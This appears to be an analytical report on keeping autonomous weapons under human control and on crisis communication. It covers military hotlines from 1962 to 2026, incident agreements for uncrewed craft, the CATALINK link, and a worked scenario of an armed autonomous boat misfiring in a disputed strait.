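Only the bill would clearly save the lorry, because it would require a person to choose the munition's target, which is a form of "continue on permission". The other texts either let the munition keep operating until it reaches its limits or depend on a message that the jammer blocks.

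None of these rules would make two enemies stop at the same time. Each applies to one weapon, or to one government's weapons, regardless of what the other side is doing. A joint halt would need something like the treaty-based circuit breaker for all sides that Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose.

Identical national rules would not produce one either. Suppose two armies both adopt the bill's rule on lost contact, and each launches a hundred drones. One side has better jammers and cuts off eighty of the enemy's drones, while losing contact with only ten of its own. Those eighty enemy drones hold fire, while the first side's other ninety keep attacking. Both governments have obeyed the same rule, but the side with weaker jammers now has a strong reason to abandon it, and probably to do so quietly.

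### Would strict rules reward an unscrupulous enemy?

In June 2026, British officials were considering whether to lift the Ministry of Defence's requirement that people always choose the targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Other NATO countries were having similar debates.

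The official has a point about the military disadvantage. Suppose jamming cuts off sixty of an army's hundred drones before an operator has chosen their targets. If the sixty attack anyway and three-quarters of them hit military targets, they make 45 useful hits and 15 wrong ones. An army that makes them hold fire gives up all 45 useful hits to avoid the 15 wrong ones, while an enemy without such a rule does not. The enemy also learns that it can easily stop a whole attack by jamming it.

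But some jammed drones could still be useful under a strict rule. The bill would let an operator choose a target and leave the software to guide the drone through the last part of the flight, as both armies in Ukraine already do with some of their drones. It would prohibit a drone from choosing a target after losing contact. An army can reduce how often drones lose contact before a target is chosen by using radios that are harder to jam or by putting pilots closer to the front, though both cost money and putting pilots closer gets more of them killed.

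The 15 wrong hits also harm the army itself, even if its enemy is indifferent to making similar errors. Some could fall on its own troops or on civilians it is trying to protect, and each one uses up a drone. A senior US special operations officer, quoted in the same Semafor report, gave a military reason for caution when he said that troops must be careful that AI delivers violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

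The rule's value depends heavily on where the drone is. Over empty steppe, many of the 15 wrong hits would be on wrecks and trees, and giving up 45 useful hits to avoid them makes little sense. Over the town, the wrong hits could be on buses. The bill's lost-contact rule treats both places the same, although the bill distinguishes between them elsewhere. It lets some supervised defences skip the senior review unless they fire over densely populated areas. An army would give up fewer useful hits if drones that lost contact had to hold fire only over towns. But the drone would then need to know where it was, and the enemy may be jamming satellite navigation as well.

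## How military hotlines have worked in real crises

Once a weapon has hit the wrong country, a rule about switching it off comes too late. If the forty drones that dived at the relief trucks had strayed over a border, the commander's government would need five things to explain the error over a hotline:

- *A link* that still works when ordinary telephones are busy or under attack.
- *People at both ends*, day and night, who know where to take a message.
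- *An agreed way of handling language*, so that a hurried translation does not turn an apology into a threat.
- *Authority to speak.* A duty officer who may only write the message down cannot promise that the neighbour will hold fire.
- *A habit of answering.* An officer who talks to the same office every week can tell more easily when something unusual is going on.

Engineers can supply the link. The rest depends on how the two governments behave, and three pairs of rivals have behaved very differently.

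### From a twelve-hour delay to a teleprinter

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow had no direct link. According to Maranzani's *In Case of Emergency* (2013), American officials needed more than 12 hours to process one message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020) recounts that President Kennedy's advisers at one point had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess which reflected his intentions.

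A direct link between the United States and the Soviet Union was proposed as early as 1958, without success. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States proposed one in December 1962 and the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963. They signed an agreement on 20 June, about six months after the US proposal, and the link began working on 30 August.

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) made each government responsible for keeping the link running on its own territory and for getting messages promptly to its leader. According to FAS's *Hotline*, the American negotiators wanted to reserve the link, as a rule, for emergencies that moved too fast for normal consultation.

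The agreement provided for teleprinters, machines that type out messages, linked by one wire circuit and one radio circuit. The hotline was never a red telephone, and Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) says that the technology for a telephone link was not available. Text also had advantages. Each side could write in its own language and leave the translation to the receiver's experts, who could check a doubtful word. A leader could also consult advisers before replying, which is awkward during a phone call.

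Operators tested the link every hour with harmless passages of prose, so they would usually notice a fault before the link was needed in a crisis. The two governments added satellites in 1978, fax in the 1980s and email in 2008. Miller cites the strategist Desmond Ball, who concluded in 1991 that the link could not keep the two capitals in touch throughout a nuclear exchange.

### Twenty messages in June 1967

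The best-documented test came in the Six-Day War of June 1967, when Israel, backed by the United States, fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan, backed by the Soviet Union. Washington and Moscow did not use the hotline as the crisis built up in the weeks before the war, but once the fighting began President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged twenty messages.

A message from Kosygin about a ceasefire on 8 June is marked 9:48 a.m., and American staff made a quick translation at 10:28, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a collection of declassified documents. Those 40 minutes were a great improvement on 12 hours, even allowing for the shorter message, but still far longer than the three minutes or so that the drone swarm would take to use itself up.

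On the same day, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and killed 34 of its crew. Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier towards the scene and used the hotline to tell Kosygin that they were going only to investigate. Soviet commanders watching those aircraft on radar could otherwise have taken them for the start of an American intervention. The government with the stray drones would need to do something very similar, except that Johnson was explaining the actions of forces that were correctly following orders.

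Two days later, Kosygin used the link to send a threat. Israeli troops were advancing in Syria, and he complained that what Johnson had told him about a halt there was untrue. He wrote that if the fighting did not stop within hours, Soviet action "may bring us into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis eased, at least partly because Israel had by then taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

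Simon and Simon (2017) argue in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* that Moscow used the link more broadly than the 1963 agreement intended because it attached no special diplomatic significance to the link. In their abstract, they also call the hotline a poor channel for crisis negotiations and say it works less well when regular diplomacy cannot match its speed. Kosygin's complaint illustrates the problem. The two leaders could exchange assurances within an hour, but Johnson could not find out or control what Israel was doing that quickly. Similarly, a government whose drones have gone astray might promise that the attack is over before it knows whether that is true.

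Later leaders also used the link to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he and an aide sent a hotline message "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow during the India-Pakistan war of 1971. Jimmy Carter said that after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan he used it to send the toughest message of his presidency. Miller concludes that the effect of a hotline depends on what leaders choose to send, but he still considers it a worthwhile insurance policy.

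### Rules for captains and an office for notices

Leaders cannot write to each other every time two warships nearly collide. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships often shadowed and harassed each other. The United States proposed talks in 1968, which led to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972. Naval staffs negotiated it in two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to practical discussion away from political attention.

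The agreement tells captains how to behave near the other side's ships. They must keep clear of its formations, signal their intentions with agreed codes, and refrain from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at it. FAS lists three further duties:

1. Each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.
2. When an incident occurs, information about it goes through the naval attaché, the officer who represents each navy in the other's capital.
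3. Delegations meet every year to review what has happened.

The signals matter most here because the people on the spot use them directly. A captain who sees the other ship signal a turn does not have to ask Moscow what it means. Autonomous weapons would need an equivalent, such as a signal that a rival's software would recognise as harmless, but an enemy would have an obvious reason to fake it.

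Politics affected even this channel. In April 1980, a few months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Navy officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché, as the agreement provided. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022).

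In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. These permanently staffed offices exchange routine notices, chiefly about missiles and arms control. Under a 1988 agreement, each side tells the other at least 24 hours before it launches a long-range ballistic missile, and says where the missile will be launched and where it will land, so that the other side's radar crews can identify it. These notices cover only planned launches, because neither side can give advance notice of an accidental one.

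### What is left between Washington and Moscow

Much of that routine traffic has stopped. Russia and the United States had exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, by early 2023, when Russia suspended its participation. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without a binding limit on their nuclear arms for the first time since 1972, according to TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026). In 2023, TASS reported that Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov had said both countries would keep sending launch notices under the separate 1988 agreement.

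On the day New START expired, American and Russian officers meeting in Abu Dhabi agreed to restore the high-level military dialogue that had lapsed in 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. and Russia agree to reestablish military-to-military dialogue* (2026). Mail.ru reported that General Alexus Grynkewich, the American commander in Europe, received authority to keep in touch with Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff.

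In June, Ryabkov said there was no dialogue with the United States on strategic stability, according to the state broadcaster RT. He also told the newspaper Izvestia that the hotlines still worked and that agreements on missile launches and large exercises remained in place, Mail.ru reported. A hotline can stay open even when neither side wants to negotiate.

Relations between Russia and NATO are in a similar state. In November 2026 Jared Kushner, President Trump's special envoy, said that Russia, NATO and Europe would need emergency hotlines after the war in Ukraine, and that nobody should be able to interrupt them. Kommersant, the Russian newspaper that reported his remarks, noted that Russia's deputy foreign minister Alexander Grushko had said in February that military hotlines with NATO still existed. If Grushko is right, the main thing missing is an agreement to keep using them.

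### An Indian missile lands in Pakistan

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, the closest real case to the stray drones at the start of this section. The missile carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Both countries have nuclear weapons. A hotline connects their directors general of military operations, who are senior army officers, and staff on the two sides normally speak every week.

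Pakistan's military described the flight the next day. Its radar operators had picked up the missile over India, flying at about 40,000 feet and more than twice the speed of sound. The missile then turned towards Pakistan, crossed the border and came down near Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside the country. The flight took just under seven minutes, less than four of them over Pakistan.

India publicly acknowledged the launch on 11 March. Pakistan's foreign ministry complained that India had said nothing until Pakistan announced the incident and asked for an explanation. Press accounts at the time reported that India had not used the military hotline to warn Islamabad. A 2005 agreement requires the two governments to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but it does not cover cruise missiles or accidents.

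Even a prompt call would have given Pakistan little time, if any, before the missile landed. Suppose an Indian officer needed two minutes to realise what had happened, two to get permission to admit it and one to reach the right person in Pakistan. The Pakistani officer would then have had less than two minutes to warn the air defences, and nobody would have had time to check the story. The call would have been far more useful in the following hours, when Pakistan was deciding how to interpret the wreckage and could have retaliated, though it chose to wait.

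Pakistan also asked whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why it had not worked. India's published findings do not settle this. Anyone sending a destruct order of the kind Frankel proposed for nuclear missiles would have had to do so within the same few minutes, having only just learned that it was needed.

India first said the cause was a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August 2022 its air force announced that a court of inquiry had blamed three officers for departing from standard procedures, and that the government had dismissed them. Even if India had called Pakistan at once, it would probably have given the wrong cause. With autonomous weapons, the first explanation is likely to be even less accurate, because investigators may need weeks to work out why the software chose a target.

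### A ceasefire by telephone in May 2025

Three years later, India and Pakistan used the same hotline to stop a fight. After gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025. Over the next three days, both countries used missiles, aircraft and large numbers of drones. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, India's director general of military operations, later said he had tried to reach his Pakistani counterpart soon after the first strikes to explain them. He said Pakistan had brusquely turned him down and told him to expect a severe response.

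On 10 May the Pakistani director called his Indian counterpart at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, and they agreed to stop all firing on land, at sea and in the air at 5 p.m. The United States had been pressing both governments, and President Trump announced the ceasefire. Pakistan credited American mediation, while India insisted that the two militaries had settled it directly. The call may therefore have carried out a decision that politicians had already made.

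It still set one time for both armies to stop, which solved a problem that the proposed battlefield circuit breaker leaves open. Each headquarters had 85 minutes to pass the order down to its units. This required an officer on each side with authority over that side's forces, but the two sides did not need a shared measure of escalation.

Even so, within hours each side accused the other of violating the ceasefire, and people in Indian-controlled Kashmir reported drones and explosions. The directors spoke again on 12 May, so each side at least had someone to ask about drones seen after the ceasefire began.

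### When Beijing does not pick up

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed without permission on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. American officials in Beijing tried for hours to reach their Chinese counterparts, who did not answer. The two countries had set up a direct line between their presidents in 1998 and signed a military maritime consultation agreement in January of that year, but their armed forces had no telephone link of their own.

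The United States and China agreed to set up a military hotline in February 2008, and it came into use that spring. One side has to ask for a call and the other has to accept it, so the hotline works only when both are willing to talk. American officials and scholars often attribute Chinese silence to the chain of command. An officer has little to gain from answering before the party leadership has settled on a position, and may have a lot to lose. If that explanation is right, Chinese officers in 2001 lacked the authority to speak, and a hotline does not give them that authority.

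At other times, one side plainly chose silence. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded by suspending its military communication channels with Washington, according to *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* in Diário de Notícias. China's foreign ministry announced that it was cancelling talks between regional commanders, a round of defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings.

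On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Immediately afterwards, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. Its defence ministry later said American conduct had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation. That June, at a conference in Singapore, the new Chinese defence minister shook Austin's hand but would not hold a meeting. The United States had placed him under sanctions, and China wanted them lifted.

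A government can show anger by refusing to talk, without moving any military forces. But the caller cannot always tell whether silence means anger, confusion or preparations for an attack. The risk of misreading it was modest in the balloon case, because the balloon was already down and neither side was about to fire again. That risk would be much greater while armed drones were still in the air.

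Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023. Their senior officers spoke by video that December, and the defence ministers followed in April 2024. But contacts through the restored channel remained limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

The Chinese and American militaries have met often in 2026. Their maritime safety group met in Hawaii in May, as Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026) reported, and again in Shanghai in November. In August the American commander in the Pacific and the head of China's Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, held their first in-person talks in two years. After a presidential summit in September, China announced that the two militaries would soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Sputnik's *Chinese, US Military to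 Sign Memorandum on Strengthening Contacts in Crisis* (2026). The White House separately announced a channel for incidents involving AI.

Officers from both sides met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. The Pentagon said they talked about additional channels but gave no details. Diário de Notícias calls this the group's first meeting, while Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) calls it the fourth. Both counts may be justified, since the two militaries held talks under almost the same name in 2020.

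Diário de Notícias also notes that the American statements after the September summit did not mention the memorandum. *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* argues that governments have increasingly valued hotlines more for prestige than for their usefulness in a crisis. That is a reason to judge the memorandum by whether anyone answers calls made under it, and it has not yet been tested in a crisis.

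### Does regular contact make an answer more likely?

Technology explains few of these failures, though the slow message system was a large part of the trouble in 1962. Since then, the governments have usually had a way to reach each other, and the outcome has depended on whether they wanted to talk.

Many people who work on crisis communication conclude that regular contact predicts hotline use better than equipment does. Six of the cases allow a rough check, including one not yet discussed in this section. In March 2023 the US military said that a Russian fighter had struck the propeller of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, which Russia denied. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day, although their high-level military dialogue had lapsed two years earlier.

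| Crisis | Direct military or leaders' link? | Regular contact beforehand? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union, June 1967 | Yes | Hourly tests by operators, little between leaders | Twenty messages |
| US and China, April 2001 | Leaders' line only | Some maritime talks | Calls unanswered for hours |
| India and Pakistan, March 2022 | Yes | Weekly | No prompt warning |
| US and China, February 2023 | Yes | Largely suspended | Call refused |
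| US and Russia, March 2023 | Yes | High-level dialogue lapsed | Ministers spoke the next day |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Yes | Weekly | Refused on 7 May, used on 10 May |

Having a communication link is a very poor predictor of whether countries will use it in a crisis, since every pair had one and the number of messages ranged from none to twenty. Regular contact is not a much better predictor. India and Pakistan had the steadiest routine of any pair, yet India gave no prompt warning in 2022, while American and Russian ministers spoke in 2023 without such a routine.

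The balloon case fits the claim, but poor relations may explain both the cut meetings and the refused call. The South Korean news agency Newspim observes that maritime talks between Washington and Beijing tend not to take place when relations deteriorate. China cut the meetings in 2022 and refused the call in 2023 because it was angry with the United States both times. If poor relations cause both, adding meetings while relations are good may not get China to answer a call after they worsen.

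Governments called or answered when they wanted the other side to know something. Johnson wanted Kosygin to know where his aircraft were going, and by 10 May 2025 Pakistan wanted the fighting to stop. In 2022, India had an embarrassing mistake to admit and did not call. This pattern is a problem for using hotlines after accidents with autonomous weapons, because the government at fault will often be embarrassed and unsure of the facts.

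Regular contact is still useful. It probably helped the Indian and Pakistani officers agree on a time and act within 85 minutes, and the 1972 naval agreement gave American officers a known person to complain to in 1980. Six cases are too few to show much more than that, particularly since governments publicise refused calls and tend to keep quiet about calls that settled a problem before it became a crisis.

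## Proposals for a channel about incidents with autonomous weapons

A government may keep quiet about an embarrassing accident, as India did at first in 2022, so several proposals try to settle in advance who should contact whom, and about what.

### An incidents agreement for machines

The best-known proposal is in *AI and International Stability* (2021), written by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. Horowitz is a political scientist who later worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon. They called for an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the naval accord of 1972 and on prize law, the old rules for capturing ships in wartime. Prize law offers a parallel because captains months from home acted on instructions given before they left, as a drone does when it loses its link.

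The difference is that a captain can follow an order such as "defend our claims, but don't start a war". A machine follows its programming even when the rules no longer make sense. Horowitz and Scharre suggested five ways to reduce the danger:

- *Notice.* Governments would share information about autonomous craft they might send into disputed areas.
- *Rules of behaviour.* Each side could program its craft to shoot second, so that they fire only if someone fires at them.
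- *Markings.* Paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast would show how autonomous a craft is.
- *Off-limits areas.* Autonomous craft would stay out of places such as demilitarised zones and airline routes.
- *Consultation.* Officers from both sides would discuss any questions that came up, possibly over a hotline for incidents in progress.

Under the proposal, the victim of an accident could demand only consultation, because it creates no duty to explain the cause, hand over data or pay for the damage. In *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, Kahn (2023) wanted the agreement to also include a basic mechanism of responsibility and accountability.

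Horowitz restated the idea in 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He thinks the 1972 accord mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict, and that an agreement about autonomous craft would work best in peacetime. He suggests building it on the maritime talks that the United States and China already hold.

The markings look like the weakest part. A navy can paint any marking on a boat, and the same boat may switch between remote control and autonomy several times a day. Horowitz and Scharre themselves point out that operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems, so a foreign crew could easily misread a signal light on another country's, and trusting a misread signal may be worse than having no signal.

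In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Thomas Shugart, a retired US submarine officer, lists what a rival could check about a craft, including its position, speed, markings and broadcasts, and sometimes its weapons. A rival cannot readily check whether the craft is autonomous at a given moment, or under what conditions it will fire. A rule that armed uncrewed boats must stay five kilometres from crewed ships would therefore be much easier to enforce than a promise not to fire first, which nobody can test until a boat fires.

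Existing agreements leave gaps that would be fairly easy to close. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) notes that a 2014 US-Chinese memorandum on safe encounters appears to exclude uncrewed warships. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lasers at the other side's personnel, but there is no guidance on blinding a boat's cameras or jamming its controls. When a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea in 2023, the fighter's manoeuvres would have broken a 1972 accord if the drone had had a crew.

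He also wants a way to announce that a craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. Such a notice would be useful when an operator knows the link has failed. But a boat that has misidentified a target will not detect the error, and its operator may learn of it only from the explosion. Navies might also hesitate to broadcast that an expensive boat is adrift and vulnerable.

People have spent little time on these measures. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop held after the charity gave CNAS $100,000 to study the incidents agreement. One participant guessed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for autonomous craft that day than in all the years before.

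### CATALINK

An agreement also needs a communication link that works in a crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has been designing one called CATALINK for the leaders of nuclear-armed states since 2019. According to the institute's *About CATALINK*, some pairs of nuclear powers have no direct line today, and no line connects more than two of them.

The system has three parts. A leader or an aide types a message on the Puck, a simple device that sends only text. The Broker, an interface between the Puck and the outside world, picks a route for the message. One possible route is a dedicated network called ROCCS, in which stations relay messages for one another over several radio frequencies and other channels. If an attack destroys some stations, the rest can pass the message around the gap. The designers want it to work even after a nuclear exchange and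 expect messages to arrive within minutes.

Most of CATALINK's design is meant to prevent forgery and spying. AI can now imitate a leader's voice or face, which makes an unexpected telephone or video call harder to trust. Before two leaders can use CATALINK, their governments have to meet in person to exchange secret encryption keys. Each country would build its own devices using parts from suppliers it trusts, following a published design short enough for its experts to read every line. In *Security Through Simplicity*, Grosse (2020), a former head of security engineering at Google, explains the choice of cryptography. He wants the system to be simple so that suspicious rivals can review it themselves.

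Connecting all nine nuclear-armed states would take 36 exchanges of keys, one for each pair, including some between governments that barely speak to each other. The system could start with fewer. The keys would also prove only where a message came from, not whether it was true.

The European Leadership Network, which has worked with the institute, has described CATALINK as past the conceptual stage and ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. However, according to the project's public code page, the working software has exchanged a few messages and is "still a long way from a product". The institute plans to invite hackers from around the world to attack the system before anyone relies on it.

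Switzerland and Germany, neither of which has nuclear weapons, have promised support through 2027, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK* page. *The CATALINK Brief* (2026), also from the institute, acknowledges that the system needs the support of most nuclear-armed states but names none that has signed up.

Even if CATALINK were finished, it would be unsuitable for the first minutes after an accident at sea. Its developers want to reserve it for heads of government and their successors, because leaders in a nuclear crisis could not rely on it if there were any doubt about who was speaking for a country. A duty officer at naval headquarters therefore could not use it. It might help an hour later, if the leaders were involved by then and their ordinary lines were down.

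### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre had earlier called this sort of pledge a low bar in an interview in Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*. Neither China nor Russia had publicly made one at the time. The statement is still useful because starting a nuclear war is the most harmful mistake a machine could make. But it does not cover conventional weapons such as armed boats. It also allows a country to use AI to detect incoming missiles, so a leader could act on a false warning from that system without breaking the pledge.

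On 25 September 2026, after the presidents of the United States and China had met, the White House announced a channel with China for incidents involving AI. China announced a separate memorandum between the two countries' militaries.

It is unclear whether the AI channel covers weapons. "An incident involving AI" could mean a boat that opens fire or a commercial program that helps criminals break into a bank, and officials who deal with bank break-ins are unlikely to have a direct line to a fleet. It is also unclear what came of a further exchange due by November, or whether the military talks in Washington that month covered the AI channel.

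### Ten minutes in a disputed strait

Suppose two rivals, Red and Blue, claim the same strait. Blue patrols it with five armed autonomous boats programmed to fire only if fired upon. A Red patrol ship fires a warning flare at one of them from five kilometres away. The boat's software mistakes the flare for a missile and fires back two missiles, which travel at 300 metres a second. The ship's defences are in automatic mode.

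Blue's other four boats are 15 kilometres from the ship. They are programmed to help any boat under attack, but they have to come within five kilometres to fire. At 40 knots they cover about 1.2 kilometres a minute.

Blue's duty officer needs three minutes to understand what has happened, four to get permission to admit it, and three to reach the right officer in Red with an interpreter on the line. The table compares what happens in those ten minutes with and without a rule that makes all of Blue's boats hold fire and turn away as soon as one fires.

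| Time after the first shot | Without a local halt | With a local halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The boat fires two missiles | The same |
| 5 seconds | The ship's defences destroy one missile and fire at the boat | The same |
| 17 seconds | The other missile hits the ship and kills four sailors | The same |
| 30 seconds | The boat sinks, and the other four head for the ship | The boat sinks, and the other four turn away |
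| 8 minutes 36 seconds | The four boats come within range and attack; the ship's defences answer | The four boats are about 25 kilometres from the ship |
| 10 minutes | The officers start talking after a second exchange of fire | The officers start talking, and nobody has fired since the first minute |

The call cannot save the four sailors. Even a hotline that connected instantly would be useless in the first thirty seconds, because neither officer would yet know there was anything to report.

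With the local halt, the call can still prevent most of what might follow. Blue can tell Red that its remaining boats are leaving, which Red can confirm on radar. They can agree on who will rescue the wounded. Red's commanders may by now be preparing to strike the port the boats came from, and the call gives them a reason to wait.

Without the halt, the second exchange begins almost a minute and a half before anyone speaks. Blue's headquarters could try to recall the boats by radio in the meantime, but Red may be jamming the signal. Blue's commander may also believe the boat's report that Red fired first.

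The restart rule matters as much as the trigger. If the four boats waited in place for five minutes and then resumed, they would attack at 13 minutes 36 seconds, in the middle of the call. A person at Blue's headquarters should have to release them. The boats also need a link to signal to one another when one of them has fired, or a design that makes them hold fire when that link is lost.

Blue could adopt this halt without an agreement, whereas both sides would have to install the battlefield circuit breaker. Blue would lose four boats but no people if Red took advantage of the pause, because the boats carry no crew. Shugart argues that losing uncrewed craft stirs less emotion than losing people, which may let governments back down more easily. Red has already lost four sailors and still has a crew to protect, so its ship should keep shooting down missiles. But Red could require an officer's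 approval before the ship fires at boats that are moving away.

### Can Red believe that it was a malfunction?

Blue's officer now tells Red that the boat malfunctioned. A government that had ordered the attack could say the same. Horowitz observes that an accident is especially hard to prove when software is involved. A boat that has mistaken a flare for a missile looks as though it is working properly, whereas a ship with a jammed rudder goes in circles.

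Blue's claim of a malfunction is weak evidence on its own, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Red initially thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely, and that Blue would always claim a malfunction after an accident and would do so four times in five after an attack. Hearing the claim would then raise Red's estimate of the probability of an accident from 50 per cent to about 56 per cent (1 ÷ 1.8).

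Suppose Red also sees the other boats turn away. Blue would turn them back in 90 per cent of accidents, but in only 20 per cent of the attacks that it falsely blamed on a malfunction. Red's estimate of the chance of an accident rises to about 85 per cent. So the halt gives Red a reason to believe the call as well as time to receive it. The halt would be less convincing if Blue might have wanted only a single hit, because an attacker with that aim could also send the other boats home.

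Messages agreed in advance would shorten the delay. The two navies could number a few short statements, such as "one of our craft has fired without orders", "we are holding the others back" and "we do not yet know the cause". If duty officers had standing permission to send these, Blue would save the four minutes spent asking for permission and much of the time spent on interpreting. The first message should not give a cause. India later had to change its account of the stray missile, and a more suspicious rival might have treated the change as proof of a lie.

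Shared logs could provide evidence afterwards. Every minute, each boat could compute a digital fingerprint of what its sensors and software had recorded, and Blue could deposit the fingerprints with Red or a third country. A fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the recording, but if the recording were changed later, its fingerprint would no longer match. After the accident, Blue would hand over the recordings from the few relevant minutes, and Red could use the fingerprints to check that nobody had edited them since.

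This cannot rule out a fake that Blue prepared beforehand. A planner who wanted an excuse could install software that was bound to mistake a flare for a missile, and the log would then accurately record the error. Red could ask why Blue's tests had missed such an obvious fault, and would probably not get a satisfying answer.

Investigators could answer simpler questions by examining the wreckage, such as what weapons the boat carried and whether it had a working receiver. Under the 2014 memorandum, the United States and China are not supposed to salvage each other's military vessels without explicit consent. They could give that consent in advance in an incidents agreement, on condition that experts from both countries were present when anyone opened the wreck.

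Governments have good reason to dislike such disclosure. According to research cited by Lamberth and Scharre (2023), arms control is difficult because the openness that proves one side's compliance may also expose weaknesses that the other can exploit. The log that clears Blue of a deliberate attack would also show Red which flare fools Blue's boats. Horowitz also worries that disclosure could help a rival make its own AI more reliable, and so more dangerous in a war.

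Blue could limit what it reveals by sharing only the agreed minutes of the log, or by letting experts from a neutral country inspect the code and report only whether it explains what happened. Even so, some governments would rather be disbelieved than show anyone their targeting software. China may be especially reluctant, since it tends to see mutual trust as a precondition for verification, while Western governments usually hope that verification will create trust. None of this evidence would be ready within ten minutes, but it could affect what Red does a week later if Red is willing to wait.

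### Would a channel encourage risks?

A navy that has an apology ready might send its armed boats closer to a rival's ships. It might also occasionally fire on purpose and blame a software fault. Red could misuse the arrangement too, by harassing Blue's boats to learn how they are programmed to react. Shugart expects uncrewed craft to bring more confrontation, including "bloodless violence", because governments can accept losing them.

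A rule that nobody keeps can also do harm. In a crisis, one side might treat the other's violation as a reason to escalate, even though it would have ignored the same manoeuvre without an agreement.

The record of earlier agreements gives this objection only limited support. American and Chinese forces have continued to have dangerous encounters despite agreements in 1998 and 2014, and Soviet warships bumped American ones in the 1980s despite the accord of 1972. These cases show that agreements do not stop a government that wants a confrontation, but not that the agreements caused any. India and China had agreed to limit weapons along their border, and when their troops fought there in 2020, they used fists and clubs rather than firearms, though men still died.

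Negotiators could discourage false claims of malfunction by requiring Blue to pay for the damage whatever the cause, and to ground every boat with the same software until it found the fault. Red could also refuse to give Blue the benefit of the doubt about any boat that was in an off-limits area or that Blue had not announced.

But if the penalty for admitting an accident is too high, governments will stay silent, and the channel will be useless when Red most needs it. The penalty should therefore depend on the damage, which Red can see for itself, and not on the admission. Blue would then owe the same amount whether or not it called, and would have one less reason to delay calling.

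A penalty of this kind would have less effect in a serious crisis. Shugart tested his measures in a tabletop exercise about a confrontation between the United States and China, and concluded that either side might set them aside because uncrewed craft are a convenient way to apply pressure without risking lives. His most ambitious version would let a government exempt its craft at any time from every rule except the ban on carrying nuclear weapons. That would make the agreement easier to sign. The other side could suddenly lose most of the agreement's protections, but it would at least receive notice.
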